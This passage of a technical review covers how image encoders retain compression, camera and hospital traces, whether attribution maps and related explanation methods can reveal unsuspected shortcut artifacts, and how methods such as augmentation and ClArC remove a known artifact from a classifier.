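| Smartphone or not | Camera | 2 | 50.0 |
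| Exposure time | Camera | 16 | 6.3 |
| Aperture | Camera | 17 | 5.9 |
| ISO speed (sensitivity to light) | Camera | 16 | 6.3 |
| Focal length | Camera | 13 | 7.7 |

For the processing labels, the researchers applied a randomly chosen setting to each training picture, so the setting could not be predicted from the picture's content. With some vision-language encoders, the classifier identified compression, sharpening and the amount of resizing on ImageNet with more than 80% accuracy. The resizing method was the hardest to identify, although accuracy with the best encoders was still well above chance. Self-supervised encoders generally preserved the least information about processing.

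The camera labels required photographs with known settings, so the researchers collected 356,459 from Flickr. Subject and camera often go together, and a classifier could guess a long focal length from a picture of a bird. To limit this, the researchers put different photographers in the training and test sets and covered the central 95% of each picture. On the covered pictures, classifiers using any of the vision-language encoders identified the camera maker with more than 20% accuracy, and some exceeded 30%. No self-supervised encoder passed 30%, but some of them did best on other camera labels.

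These results are well above chance, but even a classifier with 30% accuracy is usually wrong about the maker. Accuracy was higher on uncovered pictures, which suggests that the classifiers also use what the pictures show.

### When the trace agrees or conflicts with the class

An encoder can preserve a trace without any effect on what a classifier does with the embeddings. To measure the effect, Ramos and colleagues labelled each test picture by its nearest neighbours, the training pictures with the most similar embeddings. They varied the processing in several ways, including these:

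- All the pictures had the same setting.
- The training pictures had one setting and the test picture another.
- Training pictures of the correct class had the test picture's setting, and all the others had a different one.
- Training pictures of the wrong classes had the test picture's setting, and those of the correct class had a different one.

Accuracy changed substantially for some encoders in the last two arrangements. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised ones the least. The researchers plot these accuracies but don't list the values. The second arrangement, which resembles an ordinary robustness test, usually lowered accuracy only slightly.

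A test that changes all the training pictures equally cannot reveal errors that arise when only some of them share a compression setting with the test picture. Suppose a training picture of the correct class has a similarity of 0.60 to the test picture, one of the wrong class has 0.55, and sharing the test picture's compression setting adds 0.08. If both or neither share the setting, the correct class scores 0.05 higher. If only the wrong-class picture shares it, the wrong class scores higher, 0.63 to 0.60.

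To test the effect of the camera, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find the other one of the same subject. All the encoders did worse when the wrong photographs came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder fell from almost perfect to below 85% when the wrong photographs came from the same type of camera instead of the other type. Since the pairs show the same subjects, this is better evidence than the Flickr results that the camera affects similarity.

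### Why some encoders keep more traces

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences between their encoders mainly to the training method and less to the data. They suggest that text in a picture helps CLIP match it with its caption, and that random cropping in SimCLR and Barlow Twins favours whatever is in the centre. These explanations are conjectures, since the study did not retrain the encoders with only one factor changed. CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other two, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

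Ramos and colleagues suggest that self-supervised encoders keep fewer traces because their training alters images heavily, for instance by blurring them or changing their colours. They tested this by training a CLIP-style encoder with and without such alterations. The alterations greatly reduced how well processing labels could be recovered and how much they affected classification, but the reduction was smaller and less consistent for camera labels. The explanation is incomplete, because SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, keeps less information about compression than other encoders of its type even though it was trained without heavy alterations.

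A further possibility is that the traces help to predict what a picture shows. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 if two labels are independent and 1 if they are as closely linked as possible:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{M \cdot \min(|Y|-1,\;|H|-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{y,h}\frac{(O_{yh}-E_{yh})^2}{E_{yh}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of pictures, $|Y|$ is the number of classes and $|H|$ is the number of compression settings. $O_{yh}$ is the number of pictures with class $y$ and setting $h$, and $E_{yh}$ is the number expected if class and setting were independent. The value was 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger version with some 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version also kept more traces. Unless the researchers corrected for chance, chance alone would give about 0.03 in ImageNet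 and 0.04 in ImageNet-21k, so the natural links between class and compression setting are weak.

The controlled experiments are more convincing. The researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 settings, assigned one to each class, and varied the share of pictures that received their class's setting. The stronger the link between class and setting, the more easily a classifier could recover the setting from the features of the resulting ResNet-50, and the more compression disturbed the network's predictions. With strong links, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same link, as expected of a shortcut. Resizing and camera maker also became easier to recover, although the researchers had changed only the compression, which suggests that the network learned to preserve fine detail in general.

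Camera settings are also linked to subjects. Among about 40 million captioned web pictures with recorded settings, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained CLIP-style encoders on three subsets of 6.4 million pictures, in which the strength of this link, measured by $V$, was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Training on the subset with the strongest link consistently made the encoder more sensitive to the type of camera used for the paired photographs.

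They also examined two ways to reduce the sensitivity. One alters the training pictures with colour changes, greyscale and blur. The other adds a linear layer after the pretrained encoder and trains it so that a classifier can no longer recover the compression setting. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The last two columns show the gap, in percentage points, between results with a favourable arrangement of traces and an unfavourable one.

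| Version | Recovery of JPEG setting (%) | Class accuracy (%) | Effect of JPEG (points) | Effect of camera type (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| With altered pictures | 30.7 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| With added layer | 31.2 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| With both | 24.7 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The alterations also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues see this as a benefit of ignoring traces, but training on greyscale pictures would probably help with black-and-white drawings anyway.

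Sensitivity to traces can also be useful. Ramos and colleagues presumed that it helps CLIP's features distinguish generated images from photographs. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks they had trained with strong compression links did this better than the ordinary network, which averaged only 57.3%.

### Hospital traces in pathology encoders

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested six pathology encoders on tissue slides from two hospitals in each of four datasets. The link between hospital and diagnosis in the training sets ranged from none ($V = 0$) to complete ($V = 1$), and the test sets had no link. Accuracy fell as the link in the training sets grew stronger, so the classifiers had used the hospital traces in the embeddings.

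The two vision-language encoders, CONCH and KEEP, kept less information about the hospital than the four encoders trained on images alone. The ranking is reversed for everyday photographs. These results do not contradict each other, because the encoders also differ in their training slides, and a stain or scanner trace is not the same as a JPEG trace. However, the difference in rankings makes it unsafe to choose an encoder by its training type. ComBat, a standard statistical correction that removes each hospital's typical shift and spread from the embeddings, lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 configurations.

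The hospital can also completely determine the diagnosis in datasets that were not built for experiments. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that each site code in The Cancer Genome Atlas stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so anything in a slide that reveals the code also reveals the cancer type. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compares 20 encoders and finds that a measure of how well their embeddings resist such traces correlates closely with how much later classifiers rely on them. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that further training made ten encoders less sensitive to scanners and stains without reducing their performance on other tasks.

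## Whether attribution maps can find an artifact nobody suspects

Attribution maps exposed several of the artifacts described so far, including the copyright tag and the padded borders, which nobody seems to have suspected. These successes do not show how often an auditor using these maps would miss an artifact, because researchers rarely publish audits that found nothing. To measure the miss rate, researchers have to plant an artifact, so that they know what a map should show.

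### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag with the letters MGH, vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class.

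They then used an insertion test to check that a network relied on the artifact. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted class, $T(x)$ the picture with the artifact added, and $j$ the class that had the artifact in training. The score is

$$S = P\big(f(T(x)) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

A network counted as reliant on the artifact if $S$ was above 0.85, and as clean if $S$ was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts.

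The study tested the plain gradient and three other attribution methods, but not LRP. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture, Integrated Gradients accumulates the gradient while blending from a black picture to the real one, and Guided Backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. The "ideal map" marks only the artifact.

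| Method | Tag: reliant network's map vs ideal map | Tag: clean network's map vs ideal map | Tag: reliant vs clean network, picture without tag | Blur: reliant network's map vs ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

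The first column of scores covers the case where the auditor already suspects the tag and looks at a picture that has one. All four methods marked the tag reasonably well, but the second column shows that they also tended to mark it in networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of clean networks matched the ideal map slightly better than those of reliant networks (0.76 against 0.71). Without an insertion or removal test, a tag that is bright in the map is therefore weak evidence of reliance.

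The third column covers the case of an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and sees only pictures without it. A high score means that the reliant network's maps look like a clean network's, so the auditor would see nothing wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown artifact. By their own scale, however, three of the four methods gave only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. That difference would be little help to an auditor, who normally has no clean network for comparison. Two clean networks trained from different starting weights may also produce different maps, and the score for such a pair would show how much difference to expect.

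The absolute values of the similarity index are hard to interpret. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied the same measures to artificial maps of simple shapes. On the first measure, a perfect map of the artifact scored 1.000 and a map of pure noise scored 0.965. The gap between the tag and the blur is still wide enough to be informative.

Guided Backpropagation's maps were the most similar between reliant and clean networks, which fits earlier research. Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies, including *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which Adebayo co-wrote. These studies found that methods which modify the backward pass and add up positive signals generally produce maps that do not depend on the weights in a network's upper layers. Those layers combine features into a decision, so these maps cannot show whether the network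 uses the tag to choose a class. Some LRP rules also favour positive contributions, so the concern may apply to them to some extent.

### Concepts, training examples and a user study

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that do not produce maps. One of them, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. For the hand X-rays, the concepts included six anatomical regions, such as the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV detected reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested for them directly, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps. The scores for the anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between reliant and clean networks, so an auditor who tested only those concepts would have had no reason to suspect a tag.

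The researchers also tried ACE, which proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. ACE put the tag in its own segment in only 25% of the examples, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

Influence functions, the other explanation method, rank training pictures by how much each one affects a given prediction. If a test picture has a tag and the most influential training pictures all have one too, the tag is a likely cause of the prediction. The auditor must first choose a test picture with a tag and then notice what the training pictures have in common.

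To see how people use these explanations, the researchers asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on artifacts. The table gives the median ratings.

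| Explanation shown | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both the warning and the TCAV scores tended to reject the reliant network. Without the warning, no explanation brought the median below the neutral midpoint. The maps still seem to have made unwarned participants less confident in the reliant network, but not enough to reject it. Their median was 4 for the clean network and 3 for the reliant one when they saw maps, and 4 for both when they saw only predictions. Experienced auditors might do better than this mixed group, but the study did not test that.

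### Evidence in the maps that people cannot see

Cardozo and colleagues replied that the explanations contain more information than people can extract from them. They replaced the human auditor with a classifier that predicts from one explanation whether the network that produced it relies on an artifact. For each artifact, they trained 200 networks to recognise simple shapes, 100 that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 140 of these networks and tested it on those from the other 60, where guessing would be right half the time.

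The table gives the classifier's accuracy on Integrated Gradients maps. The "unaffected" columns cover pictures without the artifact, from classes whose training images never had it.

| Artifact | Flat shapes, all pictures | Flat shapes, unaffected | 3D shapes, all pictures | 3D shapes, unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
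| Noise over the whole picture | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On the 3D shapes, the classifier could almost always identify a network that relied on the artifact from the attribution map of an image unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of this reliance when they looked at the maps. Learning a shortcut for one class apparently changes how a network processes images of the other classes.

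This result does not fully answer Adebayo and colleagues. The classifier learned from 70 networks that relied on the same artifact it had to detect, so the artifact was unknown only in that it did not appear in the pictures. A more relevant experiment would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes and test it on networks that rely on noise. The shapes are also far simpler than X-rays or photographs.

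### Trials of clustering

Neither study tested SpRAy, which clusters the relevance maps of many images. The trials in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* come closest to a controlled test of the method, but they have weaknesses too.

In the CIFAR-10 trial, a method based on activations instead of maps found a backdoor patch perfectly but did barely better than chance on the same patch when it appeared only on real aeroplanes. For each picture $x_i$ labelled "aeroplane", the method computes

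$$\tau_i = \big((a(x_i) - \hat{a}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the list of activations, $\hat{a}$ is their average over the class, and $v$ is the direction in which the activations vary most. The mislabelled pictures largely determine $v$, whereas a patch on a real aeroplane changes the activations much less than differences in pose, colour and background do.

The patch was probably also more common among the aeroplanes in the backdoor version. The backdoor affected 10% of the whole dataset, so if the researchers drew those pictures evenly from all ten classes, roughly half of the pictures labelled "aeroplane" had the patch, compared with a quarter in the other version. Anders and colleagues also do not report whether the second network used the patch. If it did not, there was no shortcut to find. The trial shows that a detector for backdoors can miss an ordinary artifact, but it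 does not show that relevance maps would have found it, because the researchers did not apply SpRAy to the patched aeroplanes.

They did apply it to the coloured digits, where the 8 was its only clear miss. This is a good detection rate, but the set-up favoured the method. The researchers told the algorithm to look for two clusters, which was the right number. They also kept the relevance of the three colour channels separate because they knew the artifact was a colour. Researchers often add the channels together, and an auditor who didn't know the artifact was a colour might have done so and lost some of the evidence.

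A more recent study, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), tested SpRAy under harder conditions. Most correction methods require knowing which pictures contain an artifact, so Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to identify them. They report that it struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 pictures, and the rarest combination of class and artifact made up 1% of them, or 8 training pictures and 2 validation pictures.

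SpRAy has difficulty finding rare combinations partly because of how it links maps. Under Lapuschkin and colleagues' rule, each map in a class of 100 validation pictures links to its five or so nearest neighbours. If only two pictures have the unusual combination, their maps can link to each other, but their remaining links go to maps of ordinary pictures. The two maps therefore cannot form a separate cluster, however different they look from the rest. Rare combinations matter because a shortcut gives wrong answers on them.

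### Artifacts that cover the whole picture

Adebayo and colleagues found that maps were much worse at showing reliance on blur than on a tag, even though the blur changed predictions just as reliably. An example shows why a tag is easier to see. Suppose that a network's score for a class is 10, of which 7 comes from an artifact and 3 from an object that fills a third of a 224 by 224 picture. If the artifact is a tag covering 1.5% of the roughly 50,000 pixels, tag pixels have an average relevance of about 0.0093, roughly 50 times that of object pixels, so the tag dominates the map.

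Suppose the artifact is compression or scanner noise, spread evenly over the picture. Each pixel gets an attribution of about 0.00014 from the artifact, and each object pixel gets another 0.00018 from the object. The object is more than twice as bright as the background on the map, so the network seems to rely on the object, although 70% of the score comes from the artifact.

Delzer and Bender point out that concepts that overlap in the picture, such as a background texture and a colour cast, are hard to assess because a pixel map does not separate them. Many of the traces in X-rays, generated images and camera photographs overlap in this way. A compression trace is also a relation between neighbouring pixels, so an auditor could not tell what was wrong even from a bright pixel. Attributing relevance to frequencies instead, as Kauffmann and colleagues did for the factory pictures, can expose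 such a trace. Maps from deeper layers, which Delzer and Bender recommend, can also separate overlapping concepts. With either method, the auditor has to choose the right representation before seeing the artifact.

### Maps that change while predictions stay the same

Anders and colleagues note that someone can alter a network so that its attribution maps become arbitrary while its predictions stay the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite six studies from 2019 and 2020 showing that explanations are fragile and easy to manipulate.

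A small example shows how this is possible. In the padded aeroplane pictures, some pixels are always exact copies of others. Call two such pixels $a$ and $b$. Because $a = b$ in every padded picture,

$$3a = 3b = 103b - 100a$$

Networks that use any of these three expressions make identical predictions on padded pictures. When both pixels equal 1, a map of contributions gives all the relevance to $a$ in the first version and all of it to $b$ in the second. In the third, it shows strong evidence against the class at $a$ and for it at $b$. A developer who wanted to hide a network's reliance on one region could move relevance elsewhere in the same way. An auditor of someone else's model therefore cannot treat a harmless-looking map as proof that the model does not rely on an artifact.

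Editing the picture is harder to fool in this way. Setting both pixels to 0 lowers the score by 3 in all three versions.

### Using maps to suggest hypotheses

Anders and colleagues describe the clusters SpRAy produces as candidates and say that a person must make the final decision. In their workflow, attribution maps are used to find possible artifacts, clustering reduces the number of maps that someone has to inspect, and an insertion test measures whether an artifact affects predictions. The test is necessary because some candidates, such as the garbage-truck watermark, turn out to have little effect.

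An artifact shortcut comes from the training data, so the artifact must appear in some of the training pictures. An auditor can compute maps for those pictures, unlike in the test by Adebayo and colleagues, where the auditor sees only pictures without the artifact. An artifact can be unsuspected and still appear in some of the pictures examined. But auditors should not rely on validation pictures alone, because the artifact may be missing from them, as it is from ImageNet's validation pictures of cartons.

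Random inspection can be enough if the artifact is common. About one in five PASCAL VOC horse pictures has the copyright tag, so ten randomly chosen maps would have an 89% chance of including at least one from a tagged picture. If only 1% of a class had the artifact, an auditor would need 299 maps for a 95% chance of including one from an affected picture. For a thousand classes, that is about 300,000 maps, so the auditor would need some form of clustering.

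People can miss an artifact even when the attribution map shows it. Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the aeroplane borders until they used SpRAy, which is good evidence that clustering the maps helps. But insertion and removal tests can check only candidates that have already been found, so they correct false alarms without revealing missed artifacts, which are the more serious problem for compression and scanner traces.

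Research in 2025 and 2026 has improved the measurement of known artifacts more than the discovery of unknown ones. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a coloured patch in the corner of dog pictures used for training, varying the share of patched pictures from 0% to 100%. They then put the patch on ship pictures and measured what proportion of the most important pixels fell inside it. That proportion rose with the share of patched dog pictures. This supports using maps to measure reliance on an artifact. However, the researchers knew where to look and chose test pictures with the patch, and Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps work under those conditions.

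*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) replaces image-by-image inspection with a statistical test over a dataset. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to each model, and compares the rankings between models. The test could detect an unsuspected artifact with a fixed position, such as a corner tag, but probably not one spread evenly over every block. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) locates several shortcuts in a model but relies on attributes that the auditor already knows.

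Methods that look inside a network have not solved the problem either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods. It notes that sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, show promise when the spurious feature is simple but often fail on data unlike their training data.

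A test in *Hide and Seek* (2026) checks whether explanations show that a network has stopped using the real content of a picture. The researchers plant a coloured block in a growing share of training pictures and train a new classifier at each level. They then measure the importance that each explanation method assigns to a fixed list of real concepts, 26 for a collection of faces and 103 for everyday scenes. A good method should assign less importance to these concepts as the classifier's accuracy on pictures without the block falls. The auditor does not need to name the artifact, but does need a list of legitimate concepts. An auditor with a single network would also need to know how much importance those concepts have in a sound one.

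## Methods for removing a known artifact from a classifier

Once an insertion or removal test has confirmed that a classifier relies on an artifact, developers can change the training images, the training procedure or the finished network. The methods vary in how much work they take and in what they require. Some need a label for every image that has the artifact, others need a set of examples, and a few need only a person who can recognise when the classifier is using the wrong features.

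### Deleting, cropping or masking the affected images

The simplest method is to delete every affected image and train again, which requires knowing which images have the artifact. Anders and colleagues point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that deletion also discards the useful content of those images, which matters most when data are scarce. Training a large network from scratch can also take a great deal of computation.

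Deleting the affected images would remove 1,000 of the 5,000 horses from the invented collection of 100,000 images. In the ISIC skin images, it would remove the nearly half of benign lesions that have coloured patches. Malignant lesions would then rise from about 11% to 18% of the images, so the network would probably overestimate the risk of cancer in the original population. Deletion does not work for hospital and scanner traces, because every image has them.

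Cropping requires knowing only where the artifact appears. It works for a tag in a corner, but not for Chinese characters across the middle of a carton. It can also cut off part of the object, and it changes the scale of what remains. Winkler and colleagues' cropped skin photographs, for example, produced fewer false alarms than photographs of the same lesions without ink. Developers should therefore crop every image in the same way, including those the classifier will process in use.

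Masking covers the artifact and keeps the rest of the picture, but developers need to know where the artifact is in each image. The cover can also become an artifact. If a black rectangle replaces the tag on every tagged picture in the invented collection, the probability that a picture with a rectangle shows a horse is still 0.91. Covering the same area in every image or varying the cover avoids this. In explanatory interactive learning, which Anders and colleagues describe, a person inspects explanations during training and supplies copies of the affected images in which noise or another pattern replaces the artifact.

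### Copying the artifact onto other classes

Adding an artifact is usually easier than removing one, since nobody can recover the pixels under an opaque watermark. Augmentation takes advantage of this by copying the artifact onto pictures of other classes, which keep their correct labels. If developers add the tag to 20% of the pictures without horses, to match the 20% of horses that have it, then

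$$P(\text{horse} \mid \text{tag}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = 0.05$$

Developers can make a known artifact uninformative by adding copies of it to the training pictures. Suppose 5% of the pictures show horses, and a tag appears on 20% of the horses and 0.1% of the rest. A tagged picture then shows a horse with probability 0.91. If developers add the tag to other pictures until it is equally common in both groups, the probability falls to 0.05, the overall frequency of horses, so the tag no longer helps to predict the class. Developers don't need to know which pictures are already tagged. If they add the tag to a random half of the whole collection, it appears on 60% of the horses and about 50% of the rest, and the probability falls to about 0.06. They need a realistic copy of the artifact, and if it comes in several versions, like the copyright notices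 on the PASCAL VOC horses, copying one version may leave the others informative.

Augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC), developed by Anders and colleagues, belongs to a family of methods called class artifact compensation (ClArC) that make a network insensitive to a known artifact. If a mark looks the same in every picture, they cut it out of an affected image and blend it into others. Each pixel becomes $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha z$, where $x$ is the original value, and $z$ and $\alpha$ are the mark's value and opacity at that pixel.

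The first test used handwritten digits and networks that had learned to associate a colour with one digit. All the networks were about 99% accurate on ordinary test images, but when every test digit had the colour, accuracy fell to as little as 10%. After further training in which 20% of the images of each digit had the colour, accuracy on coloured digits was close to 99%.

On ImageNet, they trained VGG16 with augmentation for ten more rounds on 100 classes, and compared it with a copy trained for the same additional rounds on unaltered pictures. When every validation picture had the jigsaw pattern, the copy's accuracy fell sharply, while the augmented network's recovered to about 50%. Augmentation also helped with the Chinese characters and slightly with the mannequin heads, but not with marks that had barely affected the network. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not visibly fall.

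### Estimating the artifact direction

A coloured patch on the skin has a different shape and position in every picture, so one pasted copy cannot represent it. ClArC can instead represent such an artifact as a direction in the network's internal activations:

1. Collect a set of images with the artifact, $X^+$, and a set without it, $X^-$. Both sets normally come from the same class, so that the direction does not simply represent the class.
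2. Run the images through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the two sets differ, and scale it to length 1.

In a simple example, Anders and colleagues find $v$ by subtracting the average of $X^-$ from the average of $X^+$. In their experiments with networks, they instead train a linear support vector machine to separate the two sets and use its weights as $v$.

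The choice matters because the weights that best separate two sets need not point in the direction in which the artifact moves the activations. For instance, a classifier may give weight to an unrelated feature because it cancels out noise. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) added an artifact to clean images and recorded how the activations of a ResNet-18 changed. The table gives the cosine similarity between this change and the estimated direction (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). "Pattern" directions describe how activations vary with the artifact, and "filter" directions are classifier weights.

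| Artifact | Images used to estimate the direction | Pattern | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box in artificial bird pictures | Pairs with and without the box | 0.824 | 0.101 |
| Green box in artificial bird pictures | Ordinary subsets of the dataset | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| Light reflection in skin images | Pairs with and without the reflection | 0.617 | 0.343 |
| Light reflection in skin images | Ordinary subsets of the dataset | 0.469 | 0.328 |

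Even the best estimated direction accounts for only part of the change that the green box causes. If the cosine similarity for an image is 0.824, removing the estimated direction leaves a change 57% as long as the original. Some of what remains may not belong to the artifact, because the box also hides the bird's beak in some pictures.

### Adding or removing the artifact inside the network

Both versions of ClArC use the same formula. If a picture has activations $x$ at the chosen layer, then

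$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)x + vv^\top z$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $v^\top x$ is the position of the image along the artifact direction. The first term sets this position to zero without changing anything at right angles to $v$. The second term moves the image along $v$ to the position of a reference point $z$.

In the augmentative version, $z$ is the average of the images with the artifact, so the formula adds the artifact. Developers apply the formula to a random share of the images during further training. They train only the layers after the chosen one, so that $v$ keeps its meaning.

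In the projective version, P-ClArC, $z$ is the average of the images without the artifact, so the formula removes the artifact. Developers add the formula to the trained network as an extra layer, without further training.

For example, suppose a classifier has two features, one for horses and one for lettering, with weights $w = (1, 3)$ and no bias. A positive score means "horse". A tagged picture without a horse has the features $x = (-1, 2)$, so its score is $1 \times (-1) + 3 \times 2 = 5$, a false alarm. Let the artifact direction be $v = (0, 1)$ and $z = 0$. The position along $v$ is 2, so the projection subtracts $(0, 2)$ and leaves $(-1, 0)$. The score is now $-1$, which is correct. Because the classifier is linear, the projection is equivalent to changing the weights from $(1, 3)$ to $(1, 0)$.

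The result depends on the accuracy of $v$. The table adds an untagged horse, with features $(2, 0)$, and a tilted direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, that partly overlaps with the horse feature.

| Picture | Score before | Score after, v = (0, 1) | Score after, v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, no horse | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Horse, no tag | 2 | 2 | −1.6 |

With the tilted direction, the classifier still labels the tagged picture a horse but no longer labels the real horse as one. P-ClArC assumes that everything else the network represents is orthogonal to $v$, and therefore that clean images hardly vary along $v$.

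Even if the direction representing the artifact is estimated perfectly, P-ClArC only suppresses the artifact. If the network learned little about horses from the tagged pictures, the projection cannot add that knowledge, so Anders and colleagues do not expect the method to improve performance on new data. They see its strength as giving a fairer estimate of how well the network performs without the artifact.

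### Results of ClArC on ImageNet and skin images

Anders and colleagues could not paste complex artifacts onto pictures to test the correction, so they added the estimated direction $v$ to the activations and measured whether ClArC undid the effect. For VGG16 on ImageNet, they report average class scores, scaled so that the largest score for each picture has a magnitude of 1. Adding the mannequin-head direction at the fourth layer lowered the score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC brought them back to 0.87 and 0.11. Without the added direction, P-ClArC changed the average scores by at most 0.03.

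On ISIC 2019, they did the same with the direction for the coloured patches beside ordinary moles ("melanocytic nevus"). The table shows average probabilities.

| Layer | Class | Original network | Direction added | Direction added, then P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Correct diagnosis | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Input | Melanocytic nevus | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Fourth | Correct diagnosis | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
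| Fourth | Melanocytic nevus | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Tenth | Correct diagnosis | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Tenth | Melanocytic nevus | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The recovery looks impressive, but the test is largely circular. Suppose that the tester adds any multiple $c$ of $v$ to the activations. Because $v$ has length 1, $(I - vv^\top)v = 0$, and therefore

$$h(x + cv) = (I - vv^\top)x + c\,(I - vv^\top)v + vv^\top z = h(x)$$

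The projection cancels the addition exactly, even if $v$ has nothing to do with patches. Anders and colleagues mixed the activations and the direction in equal parts, so their recovery was not exact, but P-ClArC restored most of the lost probability even at the input layer, where the direction did not represent a feature of moles.

Anders and colleagues recognised this and also examined relevance maps. In three mole pictures with real patches, P-ClArC at the tenth layer reduced the relevance of the patches and increased that of the moles. At the fourth layer, the moles sometimes lost relevance too. This is better evidence that $v$ represents the patch, but it covers only three pictures.

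The same caution applies when A-ClArC is used inside the network. For all four artifacts tested, it greatly improved accuracy on ImageNet pictures with the added direction, without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures. But for a coloured pattern on ocarinas, the maps showed that the network still used part of the real pattern. Anders and colleagues suggest that the pattern varied too much, or that their examples did not define it precisely enough.

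The coloured digits provide a fairer test of P-ClArC, because the researchers coloured the images themselves. The corrected networks did better on them than the originals, though accuracy still fell slightly as more digits were coloured. Projecting out a random direction made the networks much worse.

An artifact direction estimated from one class may not work for another. In one face dataset, a network used shirt collars as evidence that a person was a man, and researchers estimated the collar direction from pictures of men only. On pictures of women, P-ClArC at the tenth layer corrected 3.1% of the errors but turned 0.9% of the correct answers into errors. If the network's accuracy on women matched its overall accuracy of 94%, that means about two corrections and eight new errors per 1,000 pictures of women. In one picture, P-ClArC removed a pearl necklace as if it were a collar.

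### Correcting only the images that need it

P-ClArC applies to every picture, including those without the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues point out that a feature can also be an artifact for one class and legitimate for another. For example, suppressing the stripes of hurdles in horse pictures could make it harder to distinguish horses from zebras.

Their reactive version, R-ClArC, runs the network once, checks a condition, and repeats the later layers with the projection only if the condition holds. It can handle several artifacts by projecting out only those that the check identifies. They test two conditions:

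- The network predicts a class that developers have linked to the artifact.
- A separate classifier detects the artifact in the picture.

They also propose stricter triggers, such as a relevance map that shows the artifact influenced the prediction, or an expert's decision.

In the two-feature example, the tilted direction changed the untagged horse's score from 2 to −1.6. Applying the correction only when the network predicts "horse" would not prevent this, because the network correctly predicts "horse" for this picture. Applying it only when an artifact detector finds a tag would leave the score at 2. Neither condition helps with the tagged picture without a horse, whose score remains 2 because the direction is inaccurate.

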